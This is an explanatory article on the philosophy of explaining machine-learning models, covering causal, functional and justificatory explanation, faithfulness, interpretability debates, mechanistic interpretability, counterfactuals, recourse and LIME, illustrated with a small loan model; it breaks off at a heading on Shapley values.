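# Causal, functional and proof-based explanations of machine-learning models

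## What are the three kinds of explanation?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to screen applicants and doctors use them to read scans, and the people affected often want to know why a model gave a particular output. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The answer can be of three kinds. A causal explanation describes what made the output occur. A functional explanation describes what the model computes, or the role that one of its parts plays in something the whole can do. A justificatory explanation gives grounds for accepting a claim, either that the model behaves in a certain way or that its output is right.

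All three kinds of explanation begin with "because", and it is easy to mistake one for another. For example, an applicant who hears a good reason for refusing a loan may assume that this reason caused the model's decision.

### A trained model and a refused loan

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes the parts of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. A developer collects a dataset, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid. Each application consists of features, the separate facts that the model receives. The model combines the features using adjustable numbers called weights, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights until the outputs are close to the recorded answers. The developer then checks the result on examples held back from training. When the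 finished model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

A very small loan model will serve as the example throughout. It receives three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant's income is high, whether the applicant has a past default, and whether the applicant has a guarantor. It has one hidden unit, a place inside the network that holds a single activation, here called *u*:

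- *u* = income high AND no past default
- output = *u* OR guarantor

In one set of weights that does this, income has a weight of +1 and a past default has a weight of −1, and *u* switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5. The model then adds *u* and guarantor, each with a weight of +1, and approves when that sum exceeds 0.5. The applicant in the example has a high income, a past default and no guarantor, so the model refuses the application.

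Six numbers describe this model completely, and a patient reader can use them to work out how it behaves. Large networks have billions of weights. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that researchers know every weight in these networks, measure them exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but still do not understand the system. The paper compares these researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body.

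A full list of weights and calculations does let one deduce the output, and some philosophers have held that such a deduction already is a scientific explanation, of the kind Carl Hempel described. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that Hempel's explanations need general laws, whereas a list of weights is a long string of particular facts. Páez also points out that in a non-linear network the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so that nobody can read the weights one at a time. Even the loan model behaves like this. A past default sinks a high earner who has no guarantor and makes no difference to one who has. (Páez adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. That is wrong for any model whose weights are open to inspection, but the other two objections do not depend on it.)

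### What is there to explain?

The question "Why did the model do that?" can be about a single output, such as a refusal, a general capacity, such as a language model's ability to add, or the whole model, meaning what it does on every possible input. It can also be about the result of training, that is, why the optimisation procedure produced this model rather than another. Buijsman gives an example of this last kind in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. Facial recognition systems were far less accurate on darker-skinned faces because the training data consisted mainly of light-skinned ones, and more representative data narrowed the gap. Studying how the finished system processes a single photograph would probably not reveal this cause.

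Räz separates the thing to be explained from the material that explains it. For example, an applicant may want an explanation of a model's output only, but the best explanation of that output may still draw on the model's internals or its training. Räz therefore calls it a misconception that applicants who do not care about a model's inner workings need no information about them.

A local explanation covers one output, or a few similar inputs, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make this distinction for the simplified models that researchers fit to complicated ones, and warn that a local approximation can mislead anyone who does not know where it stops being accurate. "Clear the default and the model will approve" is true of the applicant in the example but false of someone with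 a low income and no guarantor.

The target also depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. Miller argues that people always ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. The applicant may want to know why the model refused the application instead of approving it, or why it refused this application and approved a neighbour's. If the neighbour also earns well and has a past default, but has a guarantor, the guarantor explains the different decisions. Räz accepts that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation needs one, because a simple enough model's decision can be fully explained without one.

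With the target held at this one refusal, each kind of explanation supplies a different answer to "Why did the model refuse?"

| Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Causal | Without the past default, and with everything else unchanged, the model would have approved. |
| Functional: the mapping computed | The model approves people who have a guarantor or who combine a high income with a clean record, and this applicant fits neither description. |
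| Functional: the role of a part | The unit *u* serves to pick out high earners with clean records, and it stayed off for this applicant. |
| Justificatory: proof of behaviour | A past default always switches *u* off, and with *u* off only a guarantor can produce approval, so the model must refuse anyone with a default and no guarantor. |
| Justificatory: justification of the decision | Loans to people with a past default and no guarantor lose money, if the lender's records are accurate, so refusal was the right decision. |

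### Causal explanation

The account of causal explanation that best suits machine learning comes from the philosopher James Woodward. His *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) defends the view that to explain something is to trace what it depends on. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. A causal explanation must therefore answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about an event, not just let one derive it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who takes birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

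An intervention is an unconfounded manipulation. Woodward's later definition, which Buijsman quotes, sets four conditions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the entry in the default field (X) causes the loan model's output (Y), and changes the entry by hand (I):

1. The change I causes X. The field now reads "no default".
2. I overrides whatever else normally determines X. The entry no longer depends on the applicant's history.
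3. I affects Y only by way of X. If the same keystroke also filled in the guarantor field, an approval would show nothing about the default.
4. I is statistically independent of other causes of Y that bypass X. A researcher who cleared the default only for applicants with guarantors would break this condition.

In medicine, only a randomised experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. With a model, the researcher can set an input, such as the default field, or an internal value, such as *u*, and run the rest as usual. These two interventions give different explanations. The encyclopedia notes that a drug trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Similarly, an intervention on the inputs can show that the default mattered without showing how it affected the output inside the model.

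Causal claims also differ in how widely they hold. Woodward calls a relationship invariant over the range of interventions under which it stays true. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far one stretches it, until it breaks from overstretching. The claim "clearing the default turns refusal into approval" holds only for high earners without a guarantor, while the model's full rule holds for all eight possible combinations of features, so one can use it to answer many more what-if questions.

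Buijsman thinks explanations of a model are not, strictly speaking, causal, because a model is a mathematical function that would be the same on any machine, and only the computer running it has causes and effects. Buijsman keeps almost all of Woodward's framework but replaces causation with dependence, and grants that running the program on a changed input is usually the easiest way to find out what depends on what. The causal and mathematical accounts give the same answers as long as the hardware and code work properly, so the disagreement over what a model is does not change the experiments.

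### Functional explanation

"Function" has two senses in this field. The first is the mapping from inputs to outputs. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez uses "functional" in this sense for methods that vary the input and observe the output without examining the model's internals, and considers the understanding they provide thin. One reason to think so is that quite different mechanisms can compute the same mapping, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. For example, a second loan model could have two hidden units, one for "income high OR guarantor" and one for "no default OR guarantor", and approve when both are on. It would make the same decision as the first model on every possible application, but nothing in it would correspond to *u*.

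In the second sense, a function is the role a part plays in a capacity of the whole, such as the heart's role of pumping blood. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" questions, which request a process, and "what for?" questions, which request a purpose. "Why are planets spherical?" is a "how come?" question. "Why are ball bearings spherical?" is a "what for?" question, and it has an answer because a designer wanted them to roll. Nobody designed the hidden units of a trained network, so whether they have a purpose depends on which theory of function one accepts.

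Williams and colleagues write that, in practice, researchers often infer the role of a part by intervening on it and observing how the model's behaviour changes. They also caution against assuming that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Experience in biology suggests otherwise, since cells, organs and organisms are all proper places to look for mechanisms, and the best choice depends on what one wants to do.

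### Justificatory explanation

A justificatory explanation answers someone who doubts that the model behaves as described. It argues from the weights, or from the rule they implement, to the behaviour. When the behaviour follows from the premises, the argument is a proof-based explanation. The proof in the table establishes what the model does with every applicant who has a default and no guarantor, whatever their income, not just the one who was refused.

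Someone else may accept that the model refuses such people but doubt that it should. This person needs a justification of the decision, meaning grounds for thinking the output correct or warranted. A proof about the model does not provide these grounds, since one can prove that a bad model behaves badly. Miller defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. The lender's repayment records could justify the refusal even if a fault in the model's code caused it.

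### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it and still be false of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output). Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that the refusal was due to low income. Many applicants would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model received "income high" and no pay rise would change its output.

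The lender's repayment records can be good grounds for the refusal whether or not the model used anything like them. They are an unfaithful explanation only when someone offers them as an account of what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that neither people's opinions of explanations nor their success in using them can measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its output.

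Language models have made the problem more pressing because they explain their own answers in fluent prose. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a separate computation produces such an explanation after the answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation is connected to whatever produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge these self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which other models predicted a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

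That is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about what models will do, but weaker evidence that they describe how models do it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. An account of the second loan model in terms of *u* would predict every decision correctly but misdescribe all the steps between input and decision.

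Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. The useful question is therefore whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure this and rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary from one task or model to another.

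### Other ways of drawing the lines

The division into causal, functional and justificatory explanations is a working classification, and other authors classify explanations differently. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) finds three kinds of explanation in the European Union's data-protection law: causal, descriptive and justificatory. Its justificatory explanations give only reasons why a decision is good, so a proof that the model refuses certain applicants would not count as one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with statistical ones and with explanations by purpose or by general law. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls explanations "real" only if they are faithful to how a system computes its predictions.

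The kinds also overlap. Researchers often use interventions, which test causal claims, to find out what role a part plays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens builds causal explanation out of deduction. His method starts with premises from which the event follows in a way that mirrors its causes, then removes every premise the deduction doesn't need. For the refused loan, this removes the applicant's income and keeps the past default, the missing guarantor and the model's rule, which are also the premises of the proof.

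## What does "interpretability" mean?

People who want a model explained often ask for it to be "interpretable", which roughly means that people can understand it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers applied the word to many kinds of model, that few defined it precisely, and that they wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some researchers use "explainable" as a synonym, while others distinguish the two words.

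### Reasons for wanting interpretability

Developers usually score a model by its accuracy on examples held out from training. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when this score doesn't measure something they care about.

One such thing is trust. If trust means confidence that the model is accurate, the score already supplies it. But someone deciding whether to hand over control may also want to know which cases the model gets wrong, because a model that fails where people would succeed still needs human supervision.

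Another question is whether the model will keep working once people use it. Lipton describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This matched the hospital records, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn that treatment and made the prediction false. Credit scores have a similar weakness. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no more able to repay.

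Lipton writes that people also want interpretability so they can look for clues to causes in the world, get more information than the output alone (a doctor may want to see similar past cases), and check that decisions are fair. No single explanation serves all these purposes. An explanation of how the loan model reached its refusal would help the applicant check that the lender had entered the right facts, but it would not show that past defaults cause people to default again.

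### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed methods into those that make a model transparent, by showing how it works, and post-hoc explanations, which extract useful information from a trained model but may not show how it works. He distinguishes three forms of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the loan model. It is less clear whether a decision tree is simulatable. The tree sends each input down a path of yes-or-no questions, and that path can be short even when the whole tree is enormous.

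A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan model passes this test too, since *u* stands for a high income with a clean record. Such meanings can be fragile, even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In Lipton's flu-risk example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age. If old people get vaccinated more often and catch flu more often, a model that doesn't receive age may give vaccination a positive weight, so that being vaccinated raises the predicted risk.

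Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep (many-layered) networks. Räz still listed the success of their training as an open problem in 2024, although mathematicians had proofs for some very simple networks. The loan model's six numbers don't establish its algorithmic transparency either, because one can't tell from them whether training on next year's applications would produce the same six.

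Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, maps of the parts of an input that most affect one output, and examples that the model treats as similar. A developer can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since we cannot follow the workings of someone's brain but the person can give us a reason afterwards. That reason may be false. Journalists and social scientists have found that colleges attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real basis was often racial or gender discrimination.

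These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but one with ten thousand features is harder to simulate than a small network. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, and the weights on those features may mean nothing to a reader. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs with obvious meanings, such as words or pixels. They also learn rich representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its aim and show that the explanation achieves it.

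### Krishnan's case against the concept

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, draws a more radical conclusion from the same confusion. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Interpretable", "explicable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can assess whether a technical property, such as having few weights, correctly defines it.
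3. In many cases people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination.
4. People can often reach these ends by methods that don't look like interpreting an algorithm.
5. A focus on interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem, and hides the others. Where possible, people should discuss the ends directly.

A lender who worries that a model treats women unfairly can compare the model's approvals and errors for men and women without looking inside it.

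Krishnan's argument in *Against Interpretability* rests partly on the difference between causes and justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper quotes a comparison with a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be accurate and still give no grounds for accepting the answer. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's concession that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

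The second step is weaker than it looks, because Lipton's narrower terms are precise enough to test. For example, one can test simulatability by giving people a model and a time limit and checking whether they can compute its outputs. This would not show that "interpretability" really means simulatability, but that doesn't matter to a developer who needs a simulatable model.

### Two replies: existing theories and pluralism

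Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, answer that philosophers of science already have good accounts of explanation and that neural networks fit them. They apply four, which would explain the refused loan in these ways:

- In a deductive-nomological explanation, the refusal follows logically from a law or law-like rule together with the facts of the application.
- In an inductive-statistical explanation, a statistical law makes the refusal probable, for instance that the model refuses most people with a past default.
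- A causal-mechanical explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that led to the refusal, such as signals in the computer.
- A new-mechanist explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce such an output, here the units and the adding and switching they do.

Erasmus and colleagues then argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail that law. The longer deduction is harder to follow but just as valid. On this view, a more accurate and complicated network is as explainable as a simple one, though it may be harder to understand.

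Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. For example, the loan model's full arithmetic explains the refusal, and someone who turns it into "a guarantor, or a high income and no default" has interpreted it. They find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling but deny that it is a reason to stop defining interpretability.

This gives Krishnan the definition that is missing according to the first step, but it depends on "understandable", itself a disputed term. Making it precise would require a test of understanding, such as whether people can correctly answer what-if questions about the model.

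Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, criticize the distinction between explaining and interpreting as "rather stipulative", because computer scientists who work on interpretability usually want to understand a model, not simplify an explanation they already have. Räz adds that fitting a philosophical account doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since some arguments with the deductive-nomological form explain poorly.

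Beisbart and Räz treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as the same notion and define it through understanding. Understanding a model involves being able to answer several kinds of question about it, and different people need different answers. Someone who builds a model will mostly ask how it turns inputs into outputs, while someone whose application it rejects is more likely to ask why. People may disagree about which questions are important, but whether someone has properly answered a given question is objective.

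They also consider Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", partly because interpretability, like money, may be useful for many different purposes. I find nothing in Krishnan's argument that rules this out, and the pneumonia model shows why it matters.

If a hospital already suspected a problem with how the model handled asthma, it could test for that without interpreting the model, but otherwise it would need some way to discover what the model had learned.

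### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that interpretability has no all-purpose definition but thinks developers can still build it into models. The paper defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or a trade secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that suits its field, such as a short list of rules. Rudin recommends interpretable models for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, instead of adding a second model to explain a black box.

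The main objection to such second models is that they "must be wrong". If one matched the black box perfectly, people could use it and discard the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. Even a close match can mislead, because the second model may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

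Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability must cost accuracy. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the model. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Typing mistakes become a serious problem with that many entries. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will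 contain at least one mistake.

The comparison with COMPAS is poor evidence about complicated machine learning. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and from Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid. In that work, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought much larger gains.

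Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from models they keep secret. One proposed remedy is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Räz accepts that interpretable models are preferable where they perform as well as opaque ones, and cites evidence that they often do on tabular data. Where they perform worse, he argues, the loss of accuracy is itself a loss of truth, because the model captures less of what happens in the world. Lipton warns that using a transparent model to gain doctors' trust may be worse for their patients' health. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote weighs both interpretable design and post-hoc explanation in medicine against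 a third option, reliabilism, which is roughly the view that a method's dependable performance can be reason enough to rely on it.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that try to replace the whole model. "The model refuses anyone with a default and no guarantor" is true, even though it leaves out most of what the loan model does. When people do need a simplified model, Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true while allowing understanding to rest on simplifications, as long as users know where these are inaccurate.

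### Mechanistic interpretability

Rule lists work best on tables of meaningful features. Language models process raw text with billions of weights, and no short list of rules can replace them. Researchers who want to understand these models therefore have to study opaque networks. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the networks' internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that meet four conditions.

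| Condition | What the explanation must do | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself, which in a language model turns text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word | Explanations of the larger system, including its prompts and tools, for example from reading the model's written reasoning |
| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | Idealisations that help with prediction but may correspond to nothing in the network |
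| Causal-mechanistic | Follow the steps from input to output without gaps | Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose |
| Falsifiable | Make claims that an experiment could show to be false | Stories that would fit anything the network did |

"The unit *u* stays off because of the past default, so the output stays off too" meets all four conditions. "The unit *u* is there to find reliable borrowers" doesn't, because it states a purpose. The definition also excludes any justification of the decision to refuse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard the excluded explanations as useless. They describe the focus on models instead of systems as an accident of the field's history. This focus is a practical problem when several models work together or one model calls on outside tools, because an explanation of a single network may not account for what the system does.

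The conditions are meant to ensure explanatory faithfulness, the match between an explanation's steps and the model's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful over a given range of inputs if, at each layer, the values it predicts are close to the activations the network computes. In the second loan model, for example, the hidden units for "income high OR guarantor" and "no default OR guarantor" have the values 1 and 0 for the refused applicant, but an explanation in terms of *u* predicts a single hidden value, 0.

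How close the values must be depends on what the explanation is for. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a much more exact one. Researchers must also decide which steps of the explanation correspond to which activations, a problem the theory of causal abstraction addresses.

Even a faithful explanation may be beyond human understanding if the network relies on concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form holds that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that the field needs and do not argue that it is true.

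Williams and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" more broadly, to include older research on language and vision models, and argue that the field needs philosophers to clarify its concepts. For instance, researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a pattern of activations, and for what that pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A question about a model's features can therefore be about which things the model represents or about where it represents them.

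Williams and colleagues' most persuasive example is research on whether language models can introspect. Early experiments measured only whether models described themselves accurately. Philosophers pointed out that a model could do this by drawing inferences from general information about similar systems, without special access to its own states. Researchers then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs could. Later experiments altered models' internal states, and philosophers argued that the results established only that the models noticed a change, not that they knew what it was. This conceptual work changed both the experiments and the conclusions people drew from them. Williams and colleagues concede that researchers can do some philosophy themselves, but think that those without training in it risk reinventing old ideas.

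### Does a network have causes?

The definition of mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks contain causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ontic explanations consist of real, physical entities, but they also describe neural networks as abstract mathematical objects. An abstract object cannot cause anything, so it is not clear how both can be right.

Buijsman holds that explanations of a trained model's outputs are not causal, because people want to understand the function that training produces, and this function is the same whichever machine runs it. Erasmus and colleagues take the opposite view of a network that reads breast scans. They count feeding in the image and performing each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. Experiments seem to support their view, since a researcher can stop a computation halfway, change an activation,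 let the computation continue and observe a different output.

Buijsman can describe the same experiment as a way to find out how the function's output depends on an intermediate value. But this account has trouble explaining why we explain outputs by inputs and not the reverse, since mathematical dependence can run both ways. Suppose that clearing the default is the smallest change that would get the applicant approved. Then "had the model approved, there would have been no default" seems as true as "had there been no default, the model would have approved". Buijsman answers that every machine that runs the model must process the input before it reaches the output, so overwriting the output with "approve" would leave the application unchanged. This restores the direction, but it relies on the causal order of physical computations, which is a considerable concession to the causal account.

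The dispute matters when a machine malfunctions. A memory error might switch *u* on and cause the loan to be approved. The model as a mathematical function still maps that application to a refusal, so no account of the function can explain the approval.

Other facts about models can be explained without describing any particular computation. Buijsman's example is a conflict between definitions of fairness. Suppose that in each of two groups, a model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. If 60% of the first group would repay, the model approves 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of that group. If only 30% of the second group would repay, it approves 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. With equal error rates for the two groups, the approval rates could be equal only if the groups repaid at the same rate, or if the model approved applicants who would repay and those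 who would not equally often. Tracing the causes inside one lender's model would show how it arrived at 56% and 38%, but not that every model with equal error rates faces the same constraint.

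## Which features of the input caused the output?

Two common kinds of explanation come from changing a model's input and observing its output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. An attribution divides the output among the features by assigning each one a number. Most methods for producing either kind don't require access to the model's weights.

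### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In one of their examples, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that they would have got the loan if their income had been £45,000. By their definition, the explanation gives the values that led to the model's score and other values that would have led to a different score, with all other variables unchanged. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones.

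To find such values, Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input. The model's weights stay fixed during the search.
- y′ is the desired output, so the squared term is zero when the change achieves it.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input x and the changed one, which penalises large changes.
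- λ sets the importance of reaching the desired output compared with staying close to x. The researcher raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

In the loan example, let refusal be 0, approval be 1, and the distance be the number of changed entries. Leaving the application unchanged gives an objective value of λ, because the output is still wrong. Clearing the default gives 1, and so does adding a guarantor. Lowering the income gives λ + 1, because it changes an entry without correcting the output. If λ is greater than 1, the lowest value is 1, and two different changes reach it.

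Most models have many counterfactuals for each output, because there are several ways to reach a desired result and sometimes several acceptable results. A search for counterfactuals can also find different ones depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set, since a single counterfactual may involve only changes the person cannot make.

The answer also depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from its median in the data) and adding up the results. Large changes then add less to the total distance in features that vary widely, and the search tends to alter only a few features. The formula needs adjusting for some yes-or-no features. For example, if most applicants have no past default, the median absolute deviation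 of that feature is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They looked for counterfactuals that would give each student an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and race changed to white. After they rescaled the features, the counterfactual had a more sensible grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4, but it still changed the student's race.

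A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race alone is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would have made a difference. For example, the refused applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, and would also have got it without the default.

For images, the smallest change that alters a classification is often too slight for people to see. Such a change is a counterfactual, but it explains little. Wachter and colleagues caution that the changed input should be realistic as well as close to the original.

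Language models can write counterfactuals for their own answers, and researchers can test them by giving the model the changed text in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found self-generated counterfactuals unreliable.

A counterfactual that is correct for one applicant, such as clearing the default, may not work for others. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing methods produce just one, which gives changes that work for the person in question.

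Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always explain a decision using only changes that work for everyone. Consider an approved applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, who asks what would have led to refusal. A low income or a past default would have, but neither leads to refusal for people with guarantors, so no list of changes to this application guarantees refusal for everyone it fits.

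### From a changed input to an action

A researcher can easily clear the default field, but the applicant cannot undo a past default. Changing an input also differs from acting in the world because a counterfactual holds the other entries fixed, whereas a person who changes one thing about their life often changes others too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual shows which inputs a person needs but not how to achieve them. They use "recourse" to mean the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision.

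In their example, a model approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. With everything else fixed, this person needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary. One can then work out the effect of a raise as follows:

1. Find what is particular to this applicant. Savings of $25,000 are $2,500 more than 30% of the salary.
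2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever the salary affects. Savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.
4. Run the model on the result. The total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual raise was $25,000. Side effects can also make a recommendation fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude. The move also lowers the temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve.

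Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to change the decision only if those features don't affect any others. Finding a guarantor would meet this condition if it changed neither the applicant's income nor their credit record. For other cases, they propose searching for the least demanding action that would change the decision once all its effects are taken into account.

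This method requires the equations that connect the features in the real world, and assumes that no hidden factor influences several features. A lender would rarely know all this. Data on average effects would not be enough either. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives an example in which reasoning about averages and reasoning about one individual lead to very different results. A lender who knows what people save on average after a raise to $85,000 still doesn't know what this applicant would save. "A salary of $100,000 would have been enough" is still a correct causal explanation of the model's output, but it is poor advice.

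### LIME

Attributions describe the influence of all the features at once. One method, LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), fits a simple model g to the original model f in the neighbourhood of one input. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), it creates many altered copies x′ of the input, runs f on them, and chooses the linear model g that minimises

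Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² × π(x′) + Ω(g).

The squared term measures how far g's output is from f's on each copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalises linear models that use many features. The weights of the fitted model g are the attributions.

Suppose one applies this to the refused loan, using only the application itself and the three copies that differ from it in one entry. Without the penalty for complexity, the formula

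g = 1 − default + guarantor

fits all four perfectly, if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Income has a weight of zero, which agrees with the counterfactuals. But for someone with a low income, a clean record and no guarantor, g is 1, although the model refuses.

LIME would give the features different weights if it used a wider neighbourhood around the input. Watson and Floridi also warn in *The Explanation Game* that LIME's results tend to be unstable where the model is strongly non-linear, so a user may need to run it several times.

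### Shapley values

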